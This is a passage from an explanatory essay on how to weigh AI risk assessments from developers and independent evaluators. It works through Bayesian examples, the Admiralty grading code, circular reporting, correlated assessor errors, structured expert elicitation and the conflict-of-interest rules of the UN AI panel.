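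### A worked example

Suppose that before seeing a developer's report on its new model, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the model can take over a well-defended company network. This prior probability corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The developer also sells security software, so it gains from alarm. It would report danger with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.5 if it were not. A report of danger therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, which raises the odds to 0.45, a probability of about 31%.

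Counting gives the same answer. Out of 100 such models, 20 would be dangerous. The company would raise alarms for 18 of those and for 40 of the 80 harmless ones, so only 18 of its 58 alarms would be correct.

Now suppose the alarm comes from an independent assessor with full access, which would report danger with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the odds rise to 2 and the reader's belief rises to about 67%. This assessor misses four of the 20 real dangers, while the company misses two. The independent assessor's alarm is still much stronger evidence, because only eight of its alarms are false.

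An independent assessor with poor access might report danger with probability 0.5 if the danger were real and 0.3 if it were not. Its alarm would raise belief in the danger only to about 29%, slightly less than the company's alarm would. Nobody has put pressure on this assessor, but it has seen too little to reliably tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

### When the same assessor reports the opposite

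If the company that gains from alarm says there is no danger, belief in the danger falls from 20% to about 5%, because the company would say so with probability 0.1 if the danger were real and 0.5 if not, a likelihood ratio of 0.2. The same statement from the independent assessor with full access also lowers belief to about 5%, so the company's reassurance is as strong as the assessor's, even though its alarm was weak evidence.

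This happens because the company's bias adds false alarms without adding false reassurance. If the company ran the independent assessor's tests and then reported half of the reassuring results as alarms, it would report danger with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.55 if it were not, which is close to the assumed figures. The reassuring results it still published would be exactly as reliable as the independent assessor's.

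A company that gains from reassurance has the opposite bias. The table adds such a company, with numbers that mirror the first company's. It also adds a company whose interest could run either way, with probabilities halfway between those of the other two.

| Assessor | Probability of reporting danger if it is real | Probability of reporting danger if it is not | Belief after "danger" | Belief after "no danger" |
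|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that gains from alarm | 0.9 | 0.5 | 31% | 5% |
| Company that gains from reassurance | 0.5 | 0.1 | 56% | 12% |
| Company that could gain from either | 0.7 | 0.3 | 37% | 10% |
| Independent assessor, full access | 0.8 | 0.1 | 67% | 5% |
| Independent assessor, poor access | 0.5 | 0.3 | 29% | 15% |

The first two companies have equally strong conflicts of interest, but a warning from the second is much more credible. Knowing only that a conflict exists would not reveal this difference. AI developers often resemble the third company, so it helps to identify which kind of claim an announcement makes before deciding how far to discount it.

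Control over publication has a similar effect. Suppose a developer edits the independent assessor's reports and turns half of the alarming ones into reassuring ones. An alarm that survives the editing still raises belief to 67%, because the editing removes true and false alarms in the same proportion. But a reassuring report now lowers belief only to about 14%, instead of 5%. Editorial control therefore matters most when the published verdict favors the developer.

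### How sensitive the result is

The company's false alarm rate of 0.5 is the least certain number in the example, because it is a guess about what the company would have said if there had been nothing to find. The company's alarm would raise belief to 53% if the rate were 0.2, but would barely raise it, to 22%, if the rate were 0.8. Changing the 0.9 matters much less, since any value from 0.8 to 1 gives a result between 29% and 33%.

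The weight a reassuring report deserves depends mainly on how often the company misses real dangers. If it tested carelessly and missed 30% of them instead of 10%, its reassurance would lower belief in the danger only to 13%. A statement against interest is therefore weak evidence when the speaker has not looked very hard.

Small errors also matter for good assessors. If the independent assessor with full access raised false alarms 20% of the time instead of 10%, an alarm from it would raise belief to 50%, not 67%.

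The prior also makes a large difference. After that assessor's alarm, a reader who started at 5% would end up at about 30%, and one who started at 50% would end up at about 89%. These two readers agree about the assessor and differ only in what they believed about the model beforehand, so arguing about the assessor's honesty would not resolve their disagreement.

A sensible approach is to repeat the calculation with a low and a high value for each number. If changing a number alters the answer enough to affect a decision, that number is worth investigating. An assessor's false alarm rate is easier to guess if it has published unexciting results, as the AI Security Institute and METR have. An assessor that has published only alarms might have a high false alarm rate, or it might not be publishing its duller results.

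### The objection that only evidence counts

Some people would argue that a reader should judge the evidence and ignore the author, because a claim is true or false whoever makes it. They are partly right. LeCun's accusations about Anthropic's motives could not establish whether Chinese spies had used Claude, and calling somebody biased is much easier than finding a fault in their work.

Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* strengthens the objection by arguing that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. If so, an author's standing is a poor reason to believe a claim, and the unsupported word of any expert, even an independent one, deserves distrust. But what an expert stands to gain still matters, because it could make an ordinary bias worse.

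Most readers can't judge an assessment on its evidence alone. Goldman separates two ways in which an expert's argument can justify a non-expert's belief. In direct justification, which is what the objection demands, the non-expert has good reason to accept the premises and sees that they support the conclusion. But much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which people outside the field cannot check, and a rival expert will often dispute them. In indirect justification, the non-expert looks at how the experts perform and infers which is more likely to be right.

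When evidence is secret, even specialists can't check a claim any better than non-experts can. A professor of computer security knows what a 32-step network attack involves, but can't confirm that a model completed one on a private cyber range. Specialists also can't confirm the findings in METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's research.

When a reader depends on somebody's word, facts about that person are evidence. Goldman describes a driver who sits in a parked car with closed eyes while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic. The driver has reason to believe the descriptions, but loses it on learning that the speaker is blindfolded, even though the traffic hasn't changed. Even an honest evaluator is in roughly the blindfolded speaker's position if it has no access to the model.

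### Goldman's five kinds of evidence about experts

Goldman lists five things a non-expert can use to choose between experts who disagree: their arguments, agreement from other experts, the opinions of people qualified to judge their expertise, their interests, and their past record.

A non-expert can learn something from an argument between experts without following its details. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. OpenAI's reply to questions about its Pentagon contracts did not address the risk-forecasting clause, which is a small point against the company in that dispute. Goldman warns against relying on how quickly or smoothly an expert answers, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. AI companies employ communications staff, so this warning applies more to them than to an academic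 who speaks awkwardly.

Agreement from others adds weight to an expert's assessment only if they did not take their opinion from that expert or from a common source. If they did, their errors are likely to be correlated. Credentials and ratings from qualified people also count as agreement, since the people who award them generally share the expert's methods and basic beliefs.

As evidence that interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of research on new cancer drugs. Only 5% of the reports sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by non-profits. That gap is much larger than the one Cochrane found for drug studies in general, perhaps because these reports were economic analyses, which leave researchers more room for judgement than a trial does. Goldman concludes that a non-expert may trust an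 expert who shows no sign of bias more than one who is clearly biased, if nothing else separates them. He considers a bias shared by a whole field more serious, because outsiders can hardly see it. For instance, researchers who compete for money might habitually exaggerate how much their evidence proves. AI safety evaluators could develop the same habit, because they depend on donors who already worry about AI, and no single evaluator would look worse than its peers.

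Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence of all. He argues that non-experts can judge that record, even if they couldn't have judged the expert's statements when they were made, because a statement that only specialists can assess at one time can be easy to check later. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anybody standing there on the day will know. Similarly, outsiders can check more of Anthropic's claim about thousands of software flaws as software makers publish their repairs.

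An assessor's specific successes deserve more weight than its correct verdicts. Someone who calls every model dangerous will sometimes be right by luck. A tester that reports an unknown flaw in a particular database, which the database's maker then confirms, is very unlikely to have guessed it, because there are so many possible answers. Irregular's reports of flaws found with GPT-6 Astra could give the company this kind of record. That would be evidence of its skill at finding flaws, but much weaker evidence of its judgement of how dangerous they are.

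An assessor's past record is less helpful for judging its forecasts of rare disasters. If an assessor gives a 2% chance that a model will help somebody build a biological weapon within five years, and nobody does, that result hardly tests the forecast. Assessors also change their staff, methods and terms of access. METR's good record under one agreement does not guarantee equally good work under a narrower one.

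*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) doubts that such methods will reliably lead non-experts to a better justified judgement. But it calls the alternative, settling the question for oneself, "extremely unpromising", because experts' training gives them a significant advantage. Goldman admits that the non-expert's position is often daunting. His criteria support a moderate change of belief much better than they support certainty that one side is right.

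### When the source matters less

The objection is partly right, because readers need to know less about the author when the evidence is easier to check. The maintainers of the curl code library could check Mythos Preview's reports against the code, so Anthropic's commercial interest was irrelevant to whether those flaws were real. But that interest could still have influenced which flaws Anthropic chose to show the public, since even accurate data can be selected to flatter.

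If an independent group reruns a company's test on the same version of the model and publishes its results, the reader can use the likelihood ratio for that group and may have little need for the company's own report. Reruns are easiest on models that anyone can download, because the developer of a private model has to agree to them.

A sound method helps by limiting what an interested party can do with a disappointing result. Suppose the company in the example registers its main measure in advance, lets someone else choose the network and promises to publish whatever the result. If this reduces its false alarm rate from 0.5 to 0.2, its alarm raises belief to 53% instead of 31%, even though the company has as much to gain as before. The method has to restrict the choices that matter, so a reader should ask which decisions the company could still have made in its own favour.

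At the other extreme, a forecast about the balance of power between states has no test to rerun, so even a careful reader may not be able to justify assigning it a likelihood ratio far from 1.

### The Admiralty code

Intelligence services have long had to judge reports from uncertain sources. The Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO later adopted, gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the accuracy of its information. The table shows the grades and the average probability that 37 US Army intelligence officers assigned to each one in Samet's 1975 study, *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*.

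| Source | Average probability that its report is true | Information | Average probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 86% | 1: confirmed by other sources | 93% |
| B: usually reliable | 73% | 2: probably true | 79% |
| C: fairly reliable | 57% | 3: possibly true | 61% |
| D: not usually reliable | 36% | 4: doubtfully true | 38% |
| E: unreliable | 18% | 5: improbable | 21% |
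| F: reliability cannot be judged | none | 6: truth cannot be judged | none |

NATO's 2003 standard, since superseded, defines the grades more fully. Valentina Dragos posted the text to an online forum. The letter depends on how the source has performed before, so a new source gets an F. The number depends on how well the information fits with what is already known. A 1 requires certainty that the report comes from a different source than the existing information. Heidy Khlaaf's comments appear both in The Intercept and in a copy on her own institute's website, and someone who counted these as two sources would wrongly award a 1.

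The standard requires analysts to consider the two grades independently, because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular claim is true. An analyst using the code might give Anthropic a B for every claim in its announcement of Mythos Preview. The claim about small, poorly secured networks would rise to a 1 once the AI Security Institute had reported its own test, while the claim about thousands of flaws might get only a 3.

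### Whether analysts keep the grades apart

Only ten of the 37 officers in Samet's study treated the source's grade and the information's grade as independent. The rest expected the two to match, so that a C source would most likely come with information graded 3. When asked directly, 24 officers said they could not truly judge the two separately.

Samet also describes an earlier Army field exercise in which 87% of the ratings were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74% were B2. A grade given to three-quarters of all reports does little to help a reader tell good ones from bad.

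Samet points out that when an analyst knows nothing else about a report, the source's record is the best available guide to whether it is true. In that case, the two grades should match. But a later reader cannot tell whether the number reflects new evidence or only repeats the letter, and may count the source's reputation twice.

When the two grades conflicted, the officers relied more on the information grade than on the source grade. Asked which of two reports was more likely to be true, they chose the one with the better information grade more than 70% of the time. On average, they gave improbable information from a completely reliable source (A5) a 38% chance of being true, and probable information from an unreliable source (E2) a 56% chance. These officers were captains on a training course in the 1970s, and later experiments have not always found that analysts favour the information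 grade.

Officers also disagreed about what the ratings meant. Each officer was fairly consistent, but "fairly reliable" meant a probability of 40% to one and 80% to another. Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that such rating methods mask subjectivity in intelligence assessment instead of guiding it effectively. They would replace rigid, all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines suited to the context.

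### Letters compared with numerical weights

Samet proposed replacing both grades with a single probability or odds that a report is true, based on the source and everything else the analyst knew. A number is less ambiguous than "fairly reliable", and it can express very small chances that five grades cannot. But about 70% of the reports that analysts rate at 70% should turn out to be true, and Samet expected this accuracy to be very hard to achieve.

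A single probability also hides the analyst's prior. If an analyst rates a company's alarm at 31%, the next reader can't tell whether the analyst started at 20% and found the report weak evidence, or started at 5% and found it strong evidence. A likelihood ratio avoids this problem because readers can apply it to their own priors.

The code's main weakness for judging AI assessors is that its letter doesn't reflect whether a claim suits the source's interests. A company that gains from alarm would get the same letter for an alarm as for a reassurance, but in the worked example the alarm deserves little weight and the reassurance a great deal. The code's advantage is that readers can apply it in a minute, without false precision. A reader who dislikes arithmetic could keep the code but give each source two letters, one for claims that suit its interests and one for claims that don't.

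Averaging is another numerical method, and it suits claims about quantities. Birnbaum, Wong and Wong (1976) discuss a theory in which people who hear Egyptian and Israeli figures for the same aircraft losses average the two, giving more weight to the more credible side. This is reasonable if the two sides err in opposite directions. If both had a reason to exaggerate and did, the true figure would be lower than either of theirs, so no weighted average of the two could equal it.

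### Common errors

A common error is to discount the same conflict of interest twice. Suppose the reader in the example lowers the prior from 20% to 10% because the company profits from alarm. The reader then applies the likelihood ratio of 1.8, which already allows for the company's interest, and arrives at 17%, less worried than before the warning. The prior should come from what the reader knew about the model before the report, and the conflict of interest should affect only the likelihood ratio.

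A related mistake is to treat a biased claim as evidence for its opposite. If the company would raise the alarm whatever it found, the likelihood ratio is 1 and belief should stay at 20%. Belief should fall only if the company is more likely to raise the alarm when there is no danger than when there is, which would be very strange.

People also confuse how likely an assessor is to report a real danger with how likely a reported danger is to be real. Fewer than a third of the alarms from the company in the example are correct, but they can sound 90% reliable because the company reports 90% of real dangers. Vendors have an incentive to quote the 90% figure, so a buyer should ask how often the test raises false alarms and how common the danger is.

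Another error is to give every claim in a document the same weight. Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, for example, includes claims that serve the company's interests and an admission that doesn't, so each needs its own likelihood ratio.

Finally, readers can choose their probabilities to fit a conclusion they already like. Someone who finds an alarm unwelcome can decide that its author would have raised it anyway. This is harder if the reader writes down both probabilities before seeing the result and uses them whatever it turns out to be.

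## Combining several assessments and expert judgements

A reader who has weighed each report separately can still overcount the evidence when several reports come from one source. The best-known example involves an Iraqi informant whom Western intelligence services called Curveball.

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, a chemical engineer, reached Germany in 1999 and sought asylum. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on lorries. The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency. By September 2001 the agency had issued almost 100 reports based on this one man's account, according to the Robb–Silberman commission, a presidential inquiry that examined the intelligence failure in 2005. American interrogators never questioned him before the war.

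Other apparent confirmation of the claim was little better. The British government's dossier of September 2002 also described mobile laboratories, but Britain had got the story largely from Curveball too, through the Germans. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that four human sources supported the claim. One was Curveball, and another was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled a fabricator nine months earlier without withdrawing his report. Inspectors found no such laboratories after the invasion, and in 2011 Curveball told The Guardian he had made the story up.

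Circular reporting occurs when several channels repeat one source's claim, making it look independently confirmed. The remedy is to ask who observed what each report describes.

Claims about AI can circulate in the same way. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts, published a preliminary report in July that discusses Claude Mythos Preview. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, objects that the panel's claims about the model rest on two Anthropic pages and a post by Mozilla, which had early access to it. Mozilla was reporting on flaws in its own software, so the blog's description of these sources as an "entirely closed circle" is too strong. The blog also says the panel cited nothing later than the April launch, but Mozilla's post dates from May. Still, a reader who has already counted Anthropic's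 announcement should not count the UN report as separate evidence.

The panel's September brief on the Hugging Face attack raises the same problem. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports the panel's figures of around 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. These match the figures from the METR and Redwood Research investigation, which used records that OpenAI supplied. The panel probably took its figures from that investigation, in which case both documents depend on what OpenAI supplied. The panel's interpretation of the incident may still be useful, since its members can judge what the records mean without having collected them.

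### How many independent assessors a group is worth

More often, assessors do their own work but tend to make similar mistakes because they share data, methods, funders or outlook. These mistakes are called correlated errors, and a simple formula gives how much they reduce the value of a group.

Suppose n equally accurate assessors estimate the same quantity, such as how often a model would succeed at an attack. Each estimate has a random error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The error in the average of the estimates then has a variance of

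*σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n*

The average of k independent assessors would have an error variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent assessors that the group is worth:

*k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

The result comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They focus on normally distributed errors because they consider the normal distribution a reasonable approximation in many practical cases.

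| Assessors | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 | Worth if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |

If assessors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten assessors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that figure above two. Finding assessors who err differently helps far more than finding additional ones. If five of the ten came from a separate community whose errors were unrelated to those of the other five, the group would be equivalent to 3.3 independent assessors.

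The formula covers only random error. If every assessor overstates a danger by ten percentage points, the average will too, however many assessors there are. Nobody has measured ρ for AI assessors, so a reader has to guess it. ρ is hard to estimate until the truth is known, because it measures the correlation between assessors' errors rather than their opinions, and assessors may agree because they are all correct.

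The combined weight of several likelihood ratios also depends on whether the assessors are independent. Two warnings with a likelihood ratio of 8 each would raise the probability of a claim from 20% to 94% if they were independent, but only to 67% if one assessor had copied the other.

### What makes AI assessors err together

Shared tests are the easiest cause of shared errors to spot. Epoch AI's index of cyber ability draws partly on the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges. If the lack of defenders in those ranges makes models look more dangerous than they are, it pushes both assessments towards overstating the danger.

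Access provided by the developer can have a similar effect. The early testers who received a weaker version of Mythos Preview would all tend to understate what the later version could do. Assessors who use the same language model to analyse their records will also miss the same things the model misses.

Funders can make a field more uniform without asking for any particular answer. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, has funded Epoch AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future of AI. None of these groups has to reach conclusions the foundation likes, but foundations tend to fund people who already think their questions are important, and those people may make similar assumptions.

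Training and social ties are harder to see from outside. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) lists the positions of Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU's scientific panel on AI and chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. Kahl points out that an outsider cannot tell whether these bodies judged Bengio independently or later ones relied on earlier appointments. The UN panel's preliminary report also cites the International AI Safety Report. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between reports with different leaders and sources.

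When assessors have seen some of the same evidence, sharing only their conclusions loses information. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies how a decision maker should pool the opinions of such experts. In a simple case, two assessors each watch ten attempts by a model to break into a network, and five of these attempts are the same, so together they have seen 15 different attempts. If a reader averages the two success rates they report, the five shared attempts count twice, and the average is only as precise as a rate from about 13 separate attempts. Publishing the result of each attempt would let the reader count each one once and recover the lost precision.

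### The Delphi method

Governments often ask a group of experts about questions that no test can answer, such as how likely a biological attack is in the next ten years. A meeting is a poor way to collect their judgements, because senior people speak first and others defer to them. Structured elicitation replaces the meeting with a fixed procedure. The Delphi method is the oldest such procedure in wide use.

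Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed it in the early 1950s at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount. The procedure has four steps:

1. The organisers choose the experts and send each of them the same questions.
2. The experts answer separately and give reasons.
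3. The organisers return a summary of the answers and reasons without names, and the experts revise their answers.
4. The organisers repeat this until the answers settle or a set number of rounds is over, then report the median and often the spread.

After five questionnaires, the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest had fallen from 100 to 1 to about 2 to 1. This agreement doesn't show that the answers were accurate, because nobody ever learned the right one. The Delphi method does fairly well where researchers can check the answers. Rowe and Wright's 2001 review found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two.

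A conflict of interest can bias an expert survey before anyone answers. A sponsor that wants a high estimate can invite people known to be worried, or ask about "AI-enabled attacks" without saying how much help from AI counts. During the rounds, the organisers decide which of the experts' reasons to pass on and how to word them. Anonymity prevents a famous expert from swaying the group by reputation, but it also hides that a reassuring argument came from a company's employee. The organisers can limit these problems by publishing the selection criteria in advance, letting people with opposing interests review the wording, and passing on reasons verbatim. They could also attach a label such as "works for a developer" to each reason without naming its author.

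Experts may also move towards the median because they are tired of being outliers, so a careful reader looks at the first-round answers as well as the final ones.

### The IDEA protocol

Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea, Victoria Hemming and others developed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) partly through a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Unlike a Delphi study, the protocol lets experts talk to each other.

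Each expert investigates the question alone and gives a private estimate. For a quantity, the expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the extremes. Asking for the extremes before the best guess discourages people from fixing on one number and adding a narrow margin around it. A facilitator then shows everyone the estimates without names, and the group discusses why they differ, to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to reach a consensus. Each expert then makes a new private estimate, and the organisers combine these, usually with a simple average.

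The discussion is both the protocol's main advantage and its weakest point. Suppose a developer's employee says that unpublished tests show a model to be harmless. The other experts can't check this, but they know the employee has seen things they haven't, so some will change their estimates. The facilitator can ask what the tests involved and remind the group that they haven't seen them, but can't make the evidence public.

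The private estimates at least leave a record. If the average falls from 10% to 4% after the employee speaks, the organisers can report both figures and say what happened in between. A simple average also limits a conflicted expert's direct influence. In a group of ten, an expert who lowers their own estimate by 20 percentage points lowers the average by two. They can change it much more by swaying the other nine, so the organisers should watch the discussion more closely than the final estimates.

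### Cooke's method

The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed giving more weight to experts who turn out to be right. In his method, often called the classical model, experts answer the questions of interest along with a set of calibration questions, usually about ten, whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, experts give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

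These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If an expert's probabilities are accurate, the truth should fall into them about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score is the probability that an accurate expert would do at least this badly by chance. An information score is higher for narrower ranges, which discourages experts from playing safe with very wide ones. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

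The differences in weight can be extreme. Suppose there are ten calibration questions and two experts with equal information scores.

| Expert | Answers below the 5% value | Between 5% and 50% | Between 50% and 95% | Above the 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The usual formula gives A more than 400 times B's weight. B was far too sure, though not necessarily ignorant. Six of the ten correct answers fell outside B's ranges, when only about one should have.

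Colson and Cooke (2017) re-examined 33 studies, using some of the calibration questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to check them. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the studies on a measure that combines accuracy and informativeness. The advantage came from more informative answers, and equal weighting did slightly better on accuracy alone. Cooke has an obvious interest in his own method's success, but others can repeat the analysis.

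Performance weights are harder to manipulate than a reputation, because they depend on an expert's answers to calibration questions and not on a job title. But whoever writes those questions has a great deal of influence over the weights. Questions about the published scores of one company's models would favour that company's staff, who may already know the answers. An expert could also answer the calibration questions honestly, receive a large weight, and then give a biased answer to the question being studied. The scoring cannot detect this, because nobody knows the true answer to that question yet. The organisers can repeat the calculation without each expert in turn and report how much the result changes. Readers need to know if one employee of a developer has most of the weight.

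Finding suitable calibration questions is also difficult. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) summarise research showing that expert judgement is most reliable when problems follow regular patterns and people get frequent feedback, and that it is weak in long-range political prediction. Predicting catastrophic attacks is closer to long-range political prediction, so success at predicting next quarter's test scores is weak evidence that someone can predict a pandemic.

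The paper's lead author works at Forum AI, an evaluation company that tests candidates before they join its panels. The company assesses how thoroughly candidates reason rather than whether their answers match its own. This suits questions with no agreed answer, but it leaves the company to judge what counts as good reasoning, whereas outsiders can look up the answers to Cooke's questions.

### Excluding, recusing or disclosing

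All these methods start with choosing experts, and much of the relevant knowledge is inside companies. A panel can exclude experts with conflicts of interest, have them stand aside from certain decisions, or let them take part fully if they disclose their ties.

Excluding company staff is the easiest rule to check and makes the panel look most independent. On AI, it could also deprive the panel of expertise, because few outsiders have trained a leading model or seen one before its safeguards were in place. It can make errors more correlated too, since the remaining members might be largely academics who have read the same papers and safety researchers who share a funder. In the calculation above, drawing ten assessors from two communities instead of one nearly doubles their value. This supports keeping some industry experts, but only if their errors are mostly random rather than biased towards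 their employers.

Recusal, or standing aside, works well when a question concerns one company. An employee of Google DeepMind, for example, can leave the room while the panel discusses Google's models. Recusal works badly when the question affects the whole industry, such as whether governments should treat AI-assisted biological attacks as an urgent danger, because every expert who works for an AI company would have to leave.

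Recusal also depends on someone comparing an expert's roles. Bengio sits on the advisory board of the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which awarded a grant of up to £697,756 to LawZero, the non-profit he founded. The British government says the board has no part in choosing grants, which is an important safeguard. But when a member of the House of Lords asked what interests board members had declared and what recusal arrangements applied, the published answer addressed neither. Kahl seems right to present this as a gap in what institutions disclose rather than an accusation against Bengio.

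Disclosing assessors' ties without excluding anyone keeps all the expertise, but readers must then work out how much the ties matter. The coin-jar experiment suggests that people who disclose a conflict may also feel freer to exaggerate.

The World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, compromises by letting people with conflicts of interest attend its evaluations of suspected carcinogens as "invited specialists". They can supply knowledge but do not write the assessment or take part in the verdict. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a similar division of roles for the UN panel, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. An expert committee would draft the annual report, and a separate advisory council could review it.

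The IARC model seems best for AI military risk. Company staff could explain their tests and answer questions, then leave before the panel makes its estimates. The panel would still have to rely on facts it cannot check, but the people who supplied those facts would not also interpret them. For a narrow technical question that only insiders understand, however, it may be best to include a capped number of company experts and also publish a calculation without their answers.

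### Forecasts of AI and biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit, has published some of the few estimates of how AI changes the risk of a catastrophic epidemic. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), it surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, it fell to 0.4%.

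Most of the experts did not expect models to reach that level before 2030. Tests by SecureBio suggested that one model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Experts therefore underestimated the test scores, while those surveyed before Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had apparently expected the models to give more practical help than they did. A developer could quote one of these errors to alarm people or the other to reassure them.

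FRI's study mainly compares specialists with superforecasters, so it does not isolate the effect of working for an AI company. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects forecasts about AI progress in general, comes closer. In 2025 FRI reported no systematic differences between the forecasts of industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. This is some evidence that company staff do not merely repeat their employers' message. But the financial stakes are more direct when forecasting danger than when forecasting progress. The groups might also agree because they follow the same news and benchmarks, in which case they would tend to make the same mistakes.

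### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report synthesises existing research on general-purpose AI. The British government commissioned it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 100 experts contributed. There was no formal elicitation, so the report has no equivalent of Cooke's weights or IDEA's private estimates.

As chair, Bengio had a good deal of influence over the report. According to Kahl, he had authority over its scope and over the choice of writers and senior advisers. In 2025 the government gave notice of a £720,000 contract, awarded without competition, for Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, to employ people for the work. The reason was practical, since the writers had to answer to him. The government prepared an assessment of conflicts of interest, as the law requires. When asked to publish it or a summary, a minister said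 only that the law requires confirmation that it exists.

This is a much smaller problem than a developer paying for a test of its own product, because Mila does not sell the models that the report covers. A shared outlook is the more relevant concern, since Bengio has publicly warned about catastrophic risks from AI for several years. Reviewers who hold a different view and whom he did not choose would give readers a check on the report's emphasis.

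### The UN panel and its critics

The UN panel's founding document, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated, and members to keep disclosing them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The document also says donors' voluntary contributions are to be public, but it does not require the panel to publish its members' declarations or set any rules for recusal.

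When he proposed the panel's members in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told a United Nations press conference that they would serve "independent of any government, company, or institution". In practice, they serve in a personal capacity. Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that four of the 40 hold their main jobs at large American technology companies. He adds that governments could not agree on detailed procedures, so the panel's own leaders have to write the rules on conflicts of interest. Member states decide such rules for the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. Oweke negotiated for a bloc of developing countries that wanted governments to have a larger role in the AI panel, so he may be inclined to notice the drawbacks of their absence.

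Governments also raised objections. Ukraine pointed to a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Inquirer reports that the United States objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN chose the panel. The United States has its own interest here, since most of the leading developers are based there and it does not want an international body to have authority over them.

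The most detailed criticism came a week after the preliminary report. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) note that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and publishes no declarations of interests by individual members. They compare the panel with three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports, and the IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them.

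Tucker and colleagues state that none of this is evidence of capture. They want published declarations, a conflict-of-interest committee and recusal rules. They also object that the panel relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, even though it warns about developers assessing themselves. Their other objection, that the panel presents disagreements as a "broad consensus", matters when combining assessments. Forty experts who all put a risk at 5% and forty who split between 1% and 20% could sign the same consensus text, and readers couldn't tell from it how much the experts disagreed.

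Dignum sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she has a reason to want it to succeed and perhaps to follow her design. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network, so its criticism of another Omidyar-funded body is slightly more credible.

The United Nations' *FAQ* answers part of the criticism, though it seems to predate it. It says that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and that disclosure and members' service in a personal capacity keep its advice impartial. This addresses one way the UN might interfere, but not the missing declarations. According to Kahl, the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed measures, including recusal, where necessary. If so, the system is closer to the IPCC's than its critics feared, but outsiders still cannot see which members recuse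 themselves from what.

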